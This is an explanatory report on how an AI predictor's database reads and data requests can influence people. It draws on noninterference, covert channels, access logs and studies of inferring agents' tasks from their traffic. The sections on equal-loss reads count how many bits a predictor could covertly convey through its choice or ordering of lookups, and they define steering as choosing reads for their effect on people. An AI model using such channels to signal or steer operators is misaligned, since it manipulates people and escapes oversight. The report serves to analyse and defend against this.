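# Read queries as actions: how a predictor's lookups and data requests influence people

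## What a predictor's reads are and what it would mean for them to have no effect

A predictor is an AI system trained to give probabilities for questions about the world. Asked whether a drug injures the liver, for example, it might answer 20 per cent. *Oracle AI*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, describes a predictor as a system that takes a body of data and produces a probability distribution over possible future data. A predictor only answers questions, and people decide what to do next. Some AI safety researchers favour such systems over AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

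A useful predictor will probably also look things up before it answers. Other people sometimes see these lookups or help with them, and may behave differently as a result. This report covers how that can happen and how much it matters.

This report uses one invented example throughout. A medicines regulator asks a predictor whether a drug already on sale injures the liver. The predictor can read hospital discharge summaries, laboratory results, pharmacy records, and doctors' reports of suspected side effects. It can also ask hospital staff to run one new study. The staff have a screen that lists everything the predictor reads. The public sees only the probability that the regulator publishes.

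### How log loss rewards an honest probability

Training requires a way to score probabilities, and a standard choice is log loss. If the predictor gives probability q to "yes", the loss is −ln q when the truth is yes and −ln(1 − q) when it is no, where ln is the natural logarithm. Training adjusts the predictor to make the average loss small. Confident mistakes produce large losses. Giving 99 per cent to a false statement results in a loss of 4.6, compared with 0.69 for giving it 50 per cent.

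If the evidence supports a 20 per cent chance that the drug is harmful, the expected loss from reporting a probability q of harm is −0.2 ln q − 0.8 ln(1 − q).

| Reported probability | Loss if the drug is harmful | Loss if it is not | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.00 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 1.61 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 33% | 1.10 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The honest report has the lowest expected loss whatever the probability. For a probability p and a report q, the slope of the expected loss with respect to q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q). This is zero only at q = p, and the curve bends upward everywhere, so q = p is the single minimum.

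The result depends on weighting the two kinds of error equally. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) do not regard a classifier trained with log likelihood (log loss with the sign reversed) as goal-directed, but they think one that puts double weight on one class has a preference. In the liver example, doubling the penalty when the drug is harmful moves the best report from 20 to 33 per cent. A cautious regulator might prefer the higher number, but it would no longer be the predictor's honest estimate.

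The derivation also assumes that p is fixed. If publishing the prediction changes the outcome, p depends on the number the predictor reports, a difficulty known as performative prediction. Log loss also rewards an honest number given whatever evidence the predictor has, so the same predictor could honestly report 20 per cent after reading one set of records or 40 per cent after reading another.

### Reading before answering

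A predictor with tools works in a loop. It receives a question y and some context x. A query rule, which may be a learned part of the predictor or a few lines of handwritten code, picks a query. Ordinary software runs the query and adds the result to the context. The rule then picks another query or stops. Once it stops, the predictor gives its probability for y given everything in the context.

Some of these queries are reads, which fetch existing information and aren't intended to change anything. Others are data requests, which a person must fulfil by answering a question, taking a measurement, collecting data or running a study. Software commonly keeps an access log, a record of which system read what, and when. The predictor's operators are the people who run it, see its access logs or fulfil its data requests, including the hospital staff in the example.

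Reads are useful because they can make predictions more accurate. Suppose the laboratory records would show an excess of abnormal liver tests with probability 80 per cent if the drug is harmful and 10 per cent if it is not. Finding an excess would raise the predictor's probability of harm from 20 per cent to 67, and finding none would lower it to 5. Weighting the two results by their probabilities, the expected loss falls from 0.50 to 0.31. A rule against all lookups would be simple, but the predictor would lose that improvement.

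The best-developed plan for a predictor of this kind is Scientist AI, from Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the non-profit he founded. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed it as a non-agentic alternative to AI agents that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, formalize the core of the design. Their Predictor takes a statement and a context and estimates the statement's Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from updating initial beliefs on a fixed dataset. The dataset separates claims from facts, so "a doctor wrote that the drug is safe" is evidence of what the doctor wrote, and the Predictor must infer whether the drug is safe. Training is meant to be consequence-invariant, which means that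 it never rewards or selects a Predictor for the effects of deploying its answers. A scaffold of ordinary, auditable code provides any agency the system needs and calls the Predictor and possibly other tools. A guardrail withholds an answer if the predicted risk of harm from releasing it is too high. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. The proof covers only the Predictor, and they acknowledge that someone could still build it into an agentic system.

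Fornasiere and colleagues count three ingredients of agency: intelligence, goal-directedness, and affordances (the actions open to a system). Their examples of affordances for a language model with internet access are sending emails, executing code and querying databases. So a query is already an action on their account, if a modest one. They also write that Scientist AI performs no experiments. When two theories fit past observations equally well, it averages over them rather than looking for a test to separate them. According to the 2025 proposal, though, its predictions should help in designing experiments. The two statements are consistent if people run the experiments. But if hospital staff do a study because of the system's output, they are in effect fulfilling a data request.

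### Why reading looked harmless

The hope behind such designs is older than LawZero. They were usually called Oracle AI, which Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking inside the box* (2012) defined as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They thought it might be safer than an unrestricted AI, though still potentially dangerous. Under this definition, the system can affect the world only through its answers. Reading, on this view, only brings information in. Copying a row from a database leaves the row unchanged, and a system that learns more about livers changes only its own state.

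Early sceptics asked what a question-answering system might do before it gives its answer. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to the recurring suggestion of a superintelligence that answers questions instead of acting by itself. According to LessWrong's summary, he argued that picking true beliefs out of the many false ones is already a kind of goal pursuit, and that more computing power would help with it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, made a similar argument to Holden Karnofsky in a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published. Tallinn thought the main challenge was to make the process of calculating the answer safe, so that the system did not, for example, turn the planet into computing hardware to produce or check the answer.

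On 20 April 2011, a LessWrong user called Karl posted "Is it possible to build a safe oracle AI?", with a scheme for improving a program that predicts sequences. A commenter replied that safe oracles are appealing partly because people picture them as the Turing machine of theory, which reads its input tape and affects nothing else until it writes its answer. A real system would interact with people before it answered. It would request clarification, resources and help, and each of those exchanges would be a permitted way to influence them.

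Karl answered that the proposed system could not make requests and did not take questions in ordinary language. That seems a fair defence of Karl's design, but it doesn't apply to a predictor that is allowed to make requests, which is the sort a regulator would want. Another commenter thought the worry misplaced, because forecasts already influence people and any manipulation would probably begin there. This is a good point about a system whose answers are released unchecked, but it is weaker for one that screens each answer before release, because the reads happen before the screening.

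The 2011 objection was about requests. Whether it also applies to a silent lookup, which doesn't require anyone to do anything, depends on who can tell that the lookup happened.

### The deletion test

Computer security has a fitting test called noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). One use was in military computers shared by people with different clearances, where nothing a user did at the secret level should change what an uncleared user saw.

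The definition, which the lecture slides in Purdue University's *Noninterference* restate, works by deletion. Take two groups of users, G and G′, and any sequence of commands. Strike out every command that came from G. If what G′ can observe is the same after the shortened sequence as after the full one, whatever the sequence, then G does not interfere with G′. The formula in *Complexity and Unwinding for Intransitive Noninterference* (2013) is

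obs_u(s₀ · α) = obs_u(s₀ · purge_u(α)).

Here s₀ is the starting state, α is the sequence of actions, purge_u removes the actions of everyone the security policy bars from influencing the observer u, and obs_u is what u sees at the end.

To apply this to a predictor, put its reads in the place of G's commands and some group of people in the place of G′. A read is effect-free for a group if everything the group observes has the same probabilities as if the predictor had not made the read:

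P(the group observes o, with the read) = P(the group observes o, with the read deleted), for every possible observation o.

The definition of "no effect" uses probabilities because people behave less regularly than the state machines in the original theory. It compares making a read with deleting that read in the same situation. Comparing occasions when the predictor happened to read with occasions when it did not would be misleading, because a predictor may read more about drugs that already worry doctors. Frequent reads and worried doctors would then be correlated even if the reads had worried nobody.

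*Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) proves that the deletion test is equivalent to a second condition, that the observer must see the same thing after any two histories that match once the barred actions are removed. So if no choice of reads has any effect on the staff, a predictor also can't influence them by choosing one set of reads over another, because either way they see what they would have seen with no reads.

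A claim that a read is effect-free is incomplete unless it names the group of people it applies to. Suppose the predictor goes back to a pharmacy table that it has already taken into account. It learns nothing new and its answer stays at 20 per cent, so the regulator publishes 20 per cent and the public sees what it would have seen anyway. But the hospital staff, who are the operators, see an extra line on their screen, so the read is effect-free for the public but not for them.

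Even for the public, the result holds only as long as the staff don't act on the extra line. If a pharmacist takes it as a sign of trouble and warns some patients, deleting the read would also delete the warnings, so the read fails the test for those patients. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) addresses this kind of relay in computer security. Its definition identifies which parties may pass information to a given observer in a given sequence of actions, and deletes only the other parties' actions. This is feasible when the parties are software components under a written policy, but harder in a hospital, where staff also pass information along in casual conversation.

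The test is also strict, because a tiny shift in probability fails it just as a large one does. The size of an effect therefore needs its own measure. If staff order a liver test for 12 patients in 100 with the read and for 10 in 100 without it, the read's effect on that observation is two percentage points. Any read that changes the published answer also fails the test for everyone who sees that answer, and changing the answer is usually why someone wanted the read. Failing the test shows that a read has influence, but not whether that influence is welcome or whether there was a motive behind it. Steering means choosing reads or requests for their effect on people and not for what they tell the predictor, and a claim of steering needs separate evidence.

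According to the Purdue University slides, noninterference may be hard to apply to real systems, and it is harder still to apply to people. The original model assumes that users learn things only through the system's outputs, but a nurse also notices that the phlebotomist is unusually busy. Operators also can't observe the same day both with and without the read. They can instead randomize whether a read goes ahead and compare the averages over many occasions, which gives an estimate of the read's effect only on the observations they thought to record.

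### How a query reaches people

In the regulator's case, a query can affect people in three ways. One is through the record of the read. A search for liver failure under one drug's name appears on the staff's screen, and anyone who sees it can guess that the drug is suspected of causing liver failure, even if the search finds nothing.

Fulfilling a request also affects people. To run the new study, someone has to choose patients, draw blood and explain why. Those patients then know that somebody is worried about their livers, even if the results never reach the predictor.

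A read also has an effect through the content it returns. That content changes the predictor's probability, and the regulator decides whether to leave the drug on sale or withdraw it based partly on that probability.

Closing one of these routes leaves the others open. Hiding the screen doesn't affect the blood samples. Even if the screen is hidden and new studies are forbidden, the regulator still bases the decision on a number that depends on which records the predictor opened.

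## The record a read leaves and how much it can convey

When the predictor searches the hospital's discharge summaries for the drug's name together with "liver failure", the search leaves traces in several places, each visible to different people.

### From query to archive

The query first crosses a network. According to *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025), those along the route can include the administrators of a local Wi-Fi network, internet service providers, and governments that monitor undersea cables. Encryption hides the query's words from them, but not its timing or size, and often not the name of the site it goes to. If a search stays inside the hospital, the IT department may be the only observer at this stage. If the predictor uses an outside search service, that service receives the full text of the query.

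The database server then answers the query and adds a line to its access log, which the server's administrators can read. Most staff will never open the log, but they may see information drawn from it. A dashboard might list the latest searches or show only a daily total. An alert might go to the security team when one account opens an unusual number of patient files.

Some databases charge by the search or by the document, so the finance office can estimate from the bill how much the predictor read without seeing any of its queries. The hospital may also keep its logs for years, which lets auditors, lawyers and researchers who had no access to the live screen compare months of reads.

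The search affects anyone who sees one of these traces, but how much they can learn from the trace varies greatly. The administrator can read the query itself, while the finance office sees only a sum of money.

### What web engineers mean by a safe read

Engineers have a formal definition of a harmless read, and it permits all of these traces. Every request in HTTP, the protocol behind the web, has a method. GET fetches a page, for example, while POST submits something for the server to process. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the current standard, classes GET and a few other methods as "safe" because the client neither requests nor expects any change on the server.

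A safe request can still have side effects. Fielding and colleagues give the example of a log entry, which they count as compatible with safety even if the log eventually fills the disk and the server fails. Another example is a click on an advertisement, which often results in a charge to the advertiser's account. They don't hold the client accountable for either effect, because the client did not ask for it. They place the duty on the resource's owner. If a site has a link that deletes a page, the owner must make sure that a safe request can't trigger the deletion. Search engines can then follow every link they find without having to check whether doing so might break something.

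*The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes a new method for sending queries and defines its safety just as narrowly. A QUERY request is safe in the sense that it doesn't alter the resource it addresses.

This seems a sensible way to assign blame, but it doesn't settle whether a read influences anyone. Safety in this sense depends on what the sender asked for, not on what other people observe. The predictor has done nothing wrong by HTTP's standard, even if its search leads a pharmacist to warn patients.

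### When opening a book buys it

In the hospital, someone has to notice the read before anything further happens, but in some libraries software responds to reads automatically. Under demand-driven acquisition, a library's catalogue includes e-books that the library doesn't own, and software rents or buys a book once a reader has used it enough. NISO's *Demand Driven Acquisition of Monographs* (2014), guidance from a standards organisation for libraries and publishers, uses "trigger" for any event that causes a payment. A library can set the software to buy a book the first time it is used.

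Online shops normally keep reading and buying separate. In an O'Reilly example, a shopper clicks "submit purchase", the browser sends a POST request, and the shop charges the shopper's card. A library patron who opens an e-book to see whether it is relevant hasn't asked to buy anything. But some early library schemes didn't let patrons look at an e-book without triggering a purchase, and according to NISO, the libraries bought large numbers of books they did not need and overspent their budgets. Some of the schemes had to close within weeks.

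Later schemes added a period of free browsing. The supplier ProQuest allows five minutes per reader in any 24 hours. Reading for longer, copying, printing or downloading triggers a loan or a purchase, depending on the library's settings. Idle time can count towards the limit. If a reader looks at a few pages for two minutes, does nothing for 15 and then turns a page, the system treats this as a 17-minute browse and triggers the payment. Free browsing also appears in the usage reports.

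The library's staff see these events in summary. In *A Scenario Analysis of Demand-Driven Acquisition (DDA) of E-Books in Libraries*, Zhang, Downey and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the supplier tracks triggers and usage and shares the data with the library. NISO notes that most schemes also let libraries label payments by subject. So a librarian who never looks at individual reads might still see spending on liver disease go up.

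A predictor could cost a library a lot of money. If it opened 20 e-books to answer the liver question in a library that buys on first use, the library would own up to 20 more books, and other readers would find them in its online catalog. Hiding the access log from the librarians would not prevent this, because they decided what would trigger a purchase when they set the threshold. A threshold designed with automated readers in mind would help, as would giving the predictor an account that cannot trigger payments.

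### Confinement and the pump

Computer scientists were studying the traces left by harmless-looking operations long before language models had search tools. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The confinement problem is how to prevent the program from passing that data to the program's owner.

The obvious precautions are to stop the program from keeping data, writing to its owner's files or sending its owner messages. Lampson also looked for less obvious paths. One was the bill for using the program, since the owner has to receive a copy and the amount could carry information. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of the bill would reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question. Another path was the program's effect on how busy the computer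 was. Lampson called paths like this, which nobody intended for communication, covert channels.

Reading a file could also leak information. Some operating systems do not let one program write to a file while another has it open for reading, so a program can tell whether another is reading a file by trying to write to it. Lampson's remedy was to let the reader continue with a copy, so that the writer can proceed without detecting the reader.

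Lampson proposed a general rule that the customer should determine everything the program puts into such paths. For instance, the customer could calculate the bill from a published price list, and the operating system could slow the program down to a prescribed speed. Enforcing this might take a lot of resources, and accepting some leakage but limiting it would take fewer. Lampson also doubted that there was any rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. The trail from query to archive above is probably incomplete for the same reason.

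Military computing later produced a case even closer to a predictor's reads. Many secure systems let information flow from a low security level to a high one but not back, a restriction related to the noninterference test, so a high-level process may read low-level data. *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993), written at the US Naval Research Laboratory, compares ways of doing this. In the simplest, the low process leaves a message in a buffer and the high process reads it. The low process gets no sign of the read, so the read has no effect on the low side.

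It is also unreliable, because the low process can't detect whether the high process has read a message and may delete it too early. It also can't detect when the high process has crashed, so it keeps sending. Ordinary communication systems solve this with acknowledgements, but an acknowledgement creates a channel in the forbidden direction. The high process can affect when the acknowledgement arrives, so its timing can carry information down to the low side.

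Kang and Moskowitz's compromise, the pump, is a trusted buffer between the two processes. It stores and acknowledges each message without waiting for the high process to read it. While the buffer has room, the acknowledgement takes a fixed time and reveals nothing about the high process. Once the buffer is full, the low process must wait for the high process to remove a message, so information can leak again. The pump adds random delays to the acknowledgements to make their timing less informative.

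They measured the remaining leak by counting. If the high process could produce N(k) distinguishable sequences of responses in k ticks of the system's clock, the capacity of the channel is

C = log₂ N(k) / k bits per tick, in the limit of large k.

They found that without the random delays, the channel could carry at most one bit per acknowledgement time. If an acknowledgement takes at least ten ticks, that is at most a tenth of a bit per tick, and the delays reduce it further. They called the result quasi-secure, which is fair because the pump reduces the leak but doesn't eliminate it.

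Most databases resemble the version with acknowledgements, because the server has to receive a request before it can answer. Some cryptographic methods let a server answer without learning which record it supplied. For an ordinary read, the useful question is how much the observer can learn.

### How many bits a choice of reads can carry

A log unavoidably reveals some information. A predictor can't predict much about a drug's effect on the liver without looking up the drug, for example. But it may also be able to choose between reads that lead to equally good answers. Developers often train such systems on a final-answer loss, a penalty computed only from the answer, not from the reads that led to it. Equal-loss reads are alternative reads with the same expected final-answer loss. Since this loss doesn't favor one over another, something else has to determine which one the predictor makes.

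Suppose the predictor needs ten laboratory results and two databases hold identical copies of all ten. It can fetch each result from either database, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to fetch the set, all with equal loss. A choice among N possibilities can carry at most log₂ N bits, so this one can carry at most 10 bits.

Order can provide many more. If the predictor has to read 20 files and their order doesn't matter, it can read them in 20! ways, or about 2.4 billion billion. The ceiling is log₂(20!), about 61 bits. (An ideal predictor would give the same answer in every case. A real neural network might be slightly sensitive to the order, in which case the losses would be close but not exactly equal.)

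To see why these numbers are ceilings, let R be the predictor's choice of reads for a given question, V what an observer sees of it, and M anything the observer might learn about through the choice, such as whether the predictor already suspects the drug. The mutual information I(M; V) is the average number of bits by which seeing V reduces the observer's uncertainty about M. If M affects V only through the choice of reads, then

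I(M; V) ≤ I(M; R) ≤ H(R) ≤ log₂ N.

The first inequality holds because a partial view of the reads can't contain more information about M than the reads themselves. The second holds because a choice can't convey more information than its entropy H(R), which measures how unpredictable it is. The third holds because entropy is largest when all N choices are equally likely. Each inequality can be strict. For example, if the predictor always reads the 20 files in alphabetical order, H(R) is zero and the order reveals nothing, even though the possible orders could convey up to 61 bits.

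What an observer can see also limits how much a read can convey, because nobody can receive more bits than the base-2 logarithm of the number of different things they might see. Suppose the predictor fetches its ten laboratory results once a week.

| What the observer sees | Number of things they might see | Most they can learn about the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Every read, with the database it came from | 1,024 | 10 bits |
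| The week's count for each database | 11 | 3.5 bits |
| An alert if the first database supplied more than half | 2 | 1 bit |
| The week's total number of reads | 1 | 0 bits |

The total is always ten, so it carries no information about the choice. If the predictor could also add up to five unnecessary reads without affecting its loss, the total could take six values and carry up to 2.6 bits. The full log could still carry far more, since it would also contain the extra reads.

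People usually receive less than the table allows. A manager can't learn anything from a count of seven without knowing the usual count and what a different count would mean. Someone who remembers only whether the number was above average gets at most one bit. But an archive of full logs that grows by 10 bits a week could hold 520 bits after a year, and whoever studies it can take as long as they like.

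The number of bits also doesn't measure how much the information matters. Moskowitz and Kang argued in *Covert Channels* that analyzing capacity alone is not sufficient, and the liver example supports them. One bit is enough to reveal whether the predictor suspects the drug, which could change what a doctor prescribes, while the order of 20 files could carry 61 bits and mean nothing to anyone on the ward.

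### Inferring an agent's task from its traffic

Recent experiments have measured how much an observer can learn from the reads a task requires. Most use research agents, which are language models that search the web over many steps and write a report. These agents have more freedom than the predictor in the liver example, but their lookups leave the same kind of record.

Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, studied what an observer such as an internet provider could infer from seeing which sites an agent visits, but not the pages or the search terms. They gave an agent called GPT Researcher prompts from three public collections and recorded its visits, which covered between 65 and 78 sites per prompt on average. They showed a language model, GPT-4o, five examples of a prompt with its list of sites and had it guess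 the prompt behind a new list. Another model graded the guesses from 0 to 1 on several scales, including whether the guess had the same purpose as the original prompt and concerned the same things.

On the collection they used for most of their tests, the guesses averaged 0.77 for purpose and 0.52 for subject matter. Full web addresses raised these scores to 0.81 and 0.62, but adding the timing of the visits did not consistently improve them. So the observer could usually tell roughly what the user wanted but was often vague about the specifics.

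These grades measure similarity, not the share of prompts guessed correctly, and each collection had only 20 test prompts. A grade of 0.77 is also less impressive than it looks, because an observer who saw only 2 per cent of the sites, one or two per prompt, scored 0.35 for purpose. The score for purpose also varied between settings. It was 0.59 on another collection, and 0.57 and 0.54 with two other agents, which left less revealing trails.

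Longer records revealed more in a second experiment, in which Jeong and colleagues invented users with 32 known traits, such as employment status and health insurance, and simulated a week of research for each. After three sessions, the observer could infer six to ten traits fairly accurately for most users. After seven, it could typically infer 12 to 14, and as many as 19 for some users. This suggests that an archive reveals more than a live screen, even though both contain the same kind of entry.

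An observer who can read the search terms can infer even more. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) built 1,001 chains of questions, most of which required an agent to alternate between a company's private documents and the web. The observer, another language model, saw only the web searches, as a search provider would. When the agent was a small model, the observer guessed the questions under investigation closely enough to count as a success in 51.1 per cent of runs. The searches were often revealing only when combined, which is known as the mosaic effect.

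Gurung and colleagues then trained the agent, rewarding it only for finding and selecting the right documents. It solved more of the chains, but the observer's success rate rose to 63.5 per cent because the trained agent made more searches, 7.4 per chain compared with 3.8 before, which gave the observer more information. Adding a penalty for searches that exposed private information reduced the observer's success rate to 24.2 per cent, and the agent still solved almost as many chains.

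How reassuring that is depends on how capable the observer is. On a sample of 100 chains, Gurung and colleagues replaced the observer with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7. Opus succeeded 96.3 per cent of the time against the untrained agent, compared with 51.3 per cent for the first observer, and 75.7 per cent of the time against the agent trained with the penalty. Opus also graded its own guesses, so some of the increase may come from more generous grading. Still, even if today's observer can learn little from a log, a better model may learn much more from it later.

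The traffic between an agent and the language model it runs on can also reveal what kind of task the agent is doing. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded the encrypted traffic of teams of agents working on ten kinds of task, including coding, contract analysis and clinical reasoning. A classifier using the size, direction and timing of packets identified the kind of task with up to 90.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent by chance. With the traffic of a single agent, accuracy was between 66.5 and 78 per cent, depending on how the team was organised. However, the classifier only had to choose among the ten kinds of task, and it had been trained on labelled examples of each. Accuracy fell from 83 to 52 per cent when it was trained on teams organised in one way and tested on teams organised in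 another.

They also compared a detailed record with a total. In a separate test, they tried to identify which of ten language models had produced a response. A record can carry at most log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, of information about which model it was. The sizes of the bursts in which data arrived carried an estimated 3.02 bits and allowed 86.9 per cent accuracy, while the total volume of the response allowed only 23.1 per cent. The person with the weekly count is in a similar position to someone who sees only the total volume.

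All of these observers were trained classifiers or language models that analysed complete records. A nurse who glances at a screen does not do this, but anyone with a copy of the log could give it to a language model. The same techniques can also help with oversight. *ANT* (2026) provides a dataset for testing how well an agent's task and behaviour can be inferred from its traffic, partly because organisations need to monitor their agents without reading what users write.

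Jeong and colleagues also compared reports based on all the sites with reports based on only some of them. A language model rated the reports 8.55 with every site and 8.54 with a tenth of them, and the rating fell clearly only at 2 per cent, to 7.65. Most of the visits apparently added little. The study did not test whether any seven sites out of 70 would do equally well. If they would, the agent could choose among about 1.2 billion equal-loss sets, enough to carry 30 bits. In practice, many of the sets would probably produce worse reports, so the real number is likely smaller. But a research agent seems to have a good deal of freedom in what it reads, and its users would have trouble telling from the report how it had used that freedom.

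## How people react to seeing what a system looks up

An access log affects people only when someone reads it and changes what they think or do. Suppose a nurse sees on the hospital's screen that the predictor has opened the files of patients who took the drug and suffered liver injury. The nurse might reason that the predictor selected these files after reading thousands of records, so something in those records probably pointed to a possible problem with the drug. This inference can be sound, and the nurse can make it days before the predictor gives its answer.

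### Inferring a suspicion from a read

How much the nurse should conclude depends on what else could have led the predictor to open the files. If the regulator asks about liver injury for every drug on sale, and the predictor always starts by searching for liver disease, that first search gives no information about this drug. A later read may give some. Suppose the predictor starts with doctors' reports of suspected side effects, which look worrying for 80 per cent of the drugs that injure the liver and 10 per cent of those that don't. When the reports look worrying, it always opens the liver-injury files next. When they don't, it still opens the files with probability r, as a routine check, so the reads are more selective when r is lower.

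Under Bayes' rule, staff who see the read should multiply their odds of harm by a likelihood ratio. This is the probability that the predictor opens the files if the drug is harmful, divided by the probability that it opens them if the drug is harmless:

L = (0.8 + 0.2r) / (0.1 + 0.9r).

Staff who start at 20 per cent have odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If r is zero, L is 8, so their odds rise to 2, a probability of 67 per cent.

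| Chance of opening the files as a routine check (r) | Share of drugs for which the predictor opens them | Likelihood ratio | Staff's estimate after seeing the read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24% | 8.0 | 67% |
| 10% | 32% | 4.3 | 52% |
| 50% | 62% | 1.6 | 29% |
| 90% | 92% | 1.1 | 21% |
| 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 20% |

In the first row, the staff reach the same estimate the predictor has after reading the doctors' reports, so the read has in effect published the predictor's interim estimate. In the last row, the read has no effect, because the predictor would have opened the files whatever the reports contained.

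The staff also learn something when the predictor leaves the files closed. In every row but the last, closed files mean the reports did not look worrying, so the staff should lower their estimate to 5 per cent. A predictor that opens the files for nearly every drug can therefore still influence people when it leaves them closed.

The staff's reaction depends on the r they believe in, which may be wrong. If the predictor makes routine checks half the time but the staff think it never does, they will raise their estimate to 67 per cent when the evidence supports only 29. They could correct this by watching long enough to see that the predictor opens liver files for 62 per cent of all drugs, too often for it to be doing so only when a drug looks suspicious. Someone who has seen the screen twice can't know that.

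Once the predictor has answered, the read shouldn't matter any more, because the answer already takes the doctors' reports into account. But people may count the same evidence twice. Suppose the files contain nothing useful and the predictor reports 67 per cent. Staff who had already moved to 67 per cent when they saw the read might treat the answer as fresh evidence of the same strength. They would then multiply their odds by 8 again and arrive at 94 per cent.

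A change in belief also doesn't always change what people do. A doctor who orders a liver test whenever the estimate exceeds 40 per cent would order one only in the first two rows of the table. We therefore need evidence on whether lookups carry information about what the reader suspects, and on whether people who see them act differently.

### What downloads and blood tests reveal

There is good evidence from finance for the first of these. American companies file their accounts and other disclosures with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes them in an online database called EDGAR. The SEC's servers also log who downloads what, and researchers have matched internet addresses in the logs to investment firms. The filings are already public, but the logs also show who took an interest in them.

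*IQ from IP* used the logs from 2004 to 2015 to follow institutions as they downloaded filings about insider trading, the share dealings of a company's own executives and directors. An institution that downloaded such a filing about a company in one quarter was over 41 percentage points more likely to do so again in the next. When institutions bought shares in companies they tracked this way, the shares went on to earn abnormal returns more than 12 per cent a year higher than their other purchases did. Crane, Crotty and Umar found a smaller gap between hedge funds. Those that accessed filings earned abnormal returns 1.5 per cent a year higher than those that did not.

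An observer can learn from lookups without knowing who made them. *Information Acquisition and Expected Returns* (2021) counted the internet addresses that searched for a company's financial statements and found that an unusual number predicted the company's later share returns. A portfolio that bought some shares and bet against others based on this count earned an abnormal return of 0.8 per cent a month. A hospital manager who sees only a weekly total of the predictor's reads might also learn something from it, if the total can vary.

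Reads can even reveal a secret. An investor who buys a large stake in an American company and wants to influence its management must disclose this on a form called a 13D. The share price usually rises when the form appears. Researchers writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2020) used the EDGAR logs to identify institutions that seemed to know about such filings in advance.

These results show that access patterns are informative, but the people who traded were mostly the readers, acting on what they had read or already knew. None of the studies shows a second investor watching the log and trading on it, which would have been difficult because the SEC released the logs with a delay. *Sophisticated Investor Attention and Market Reaction to Earnings Announcements* found that the market reacted less to a company's results when more people had downloaded its filings beforehand, which fits the simple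 explanation that those people had learned something and traded on it. It counted only downloads by humans, a sensible choice if many of the automated downloads came from programs that copy everything (the last row of the table above).

Blood tests are a closer parallel to the liver example, because a doctor who orders one is looking something up, and the order stays in the patient's record. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) found that whether and when a test was ordered often predicted a patient's survival better than its result did. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review of research on daily rhythms in health, explains that hospitals collect most blood samples in the early morning to have results ready for doctors' rounds three or four hours later. A test at an unusual hour often means that someone was worried about the patient. Such a test is like a predictor's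 selective read, as opposed to a routine check.

The amount of testing also gives information about a patient's health. In *Hidden in plain sight* (2014), Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics. Anaesthetists grade patients by their general health, with class 1 for the healthy and class 4 for those with life-threatening illness. Patients in class 4 had about five times as many days with laboratory results as patients in class 1, and nearly seven times as many with medication orders.

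Such patterns can also mislead people who don't know how they arose. According to the circadian review, the blood sugar of critically ill patients appeared to vary over 24 hours, and researchers attributed this to the body clock. Later work showed that at least part of the variation arose because staff took more samples from sicker patients. Machine learning has the same problem. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model trained on blood tests and warns that the pattern of missing values may itself carry clinical information. The researchers therefore measured how much that pattern contributed to the predictions.

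This could create a loop in the regulator's case. If staff order liver tests because they saw the predictor open the files, the orders enter the hospital's records. A predictor that has learned to treat test orders as a sign of medical concern may then read them and raise its estimate, even though its own read prompted the orders.

### Names reserved after a search

Before buying a domain name (a web address), people usually check whether it is free, and whoever answers the check can see which name they want. Front-running means using that knowledge to register the name first. On 8 January 2008, Network Solutions, a registrar (a company that sells domain names), began reserving names that visitors to its site had looked up but not bought. Each reservation lasted four days, according to *Report on Domain Name Front Running* (2008), by a committee of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates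 domain names. During that time the visitor could buy the name only from Network Solutions, for $34.99 a year according to eWeek's *NetSol Abuses the Process in Order to Save It*. BetaNews' *Network Solutions taken to court over domain 'front-running'* (2008) reported that a domain-name trader sued within weeks.

Network Solutions said it was protecting its customers. In *Network Solutions is Front Running!!!*, a reply to a critic on a mailing list, Nevett (2008) argued on the company's behalf that others were buying search data from internet providers and registries and taking the names its customers wanted. Whichever account is right, a search on the company's site changed which names everyone else could buy.

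A single search is weak evidence that a name is valuable. ICANN counted 5.4 billion lookups of .com and .net names in July 2007 and 3.3 million successful registrations, or about 1,600 lookups for each registration. But acting on that evidence cost little, because a registrar could cancel a new registration for free within five days (Coull, White and colleagues, 2012, *Understanding domain registration abuses*). Companies used this period for "domain tasting", in which they registered names in bulk and kept only those that attracted visitors. When acting is free, even evidence with a likelihood ratio close to 1 may be enough to prompt it.

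Many people believed that front-running went much further than one company's open policy. ICANN's committee asked for reports and received 120 claims, but could not prove any of them. It attributed 37 per cent to domain tasting and 25 per cent to other parties who wanted the same name, while 19 per cent came with too little information to study. The people who complained had inferred front-running from a search followed by a registration, and had underestimated how often the name would have been registered without their search.

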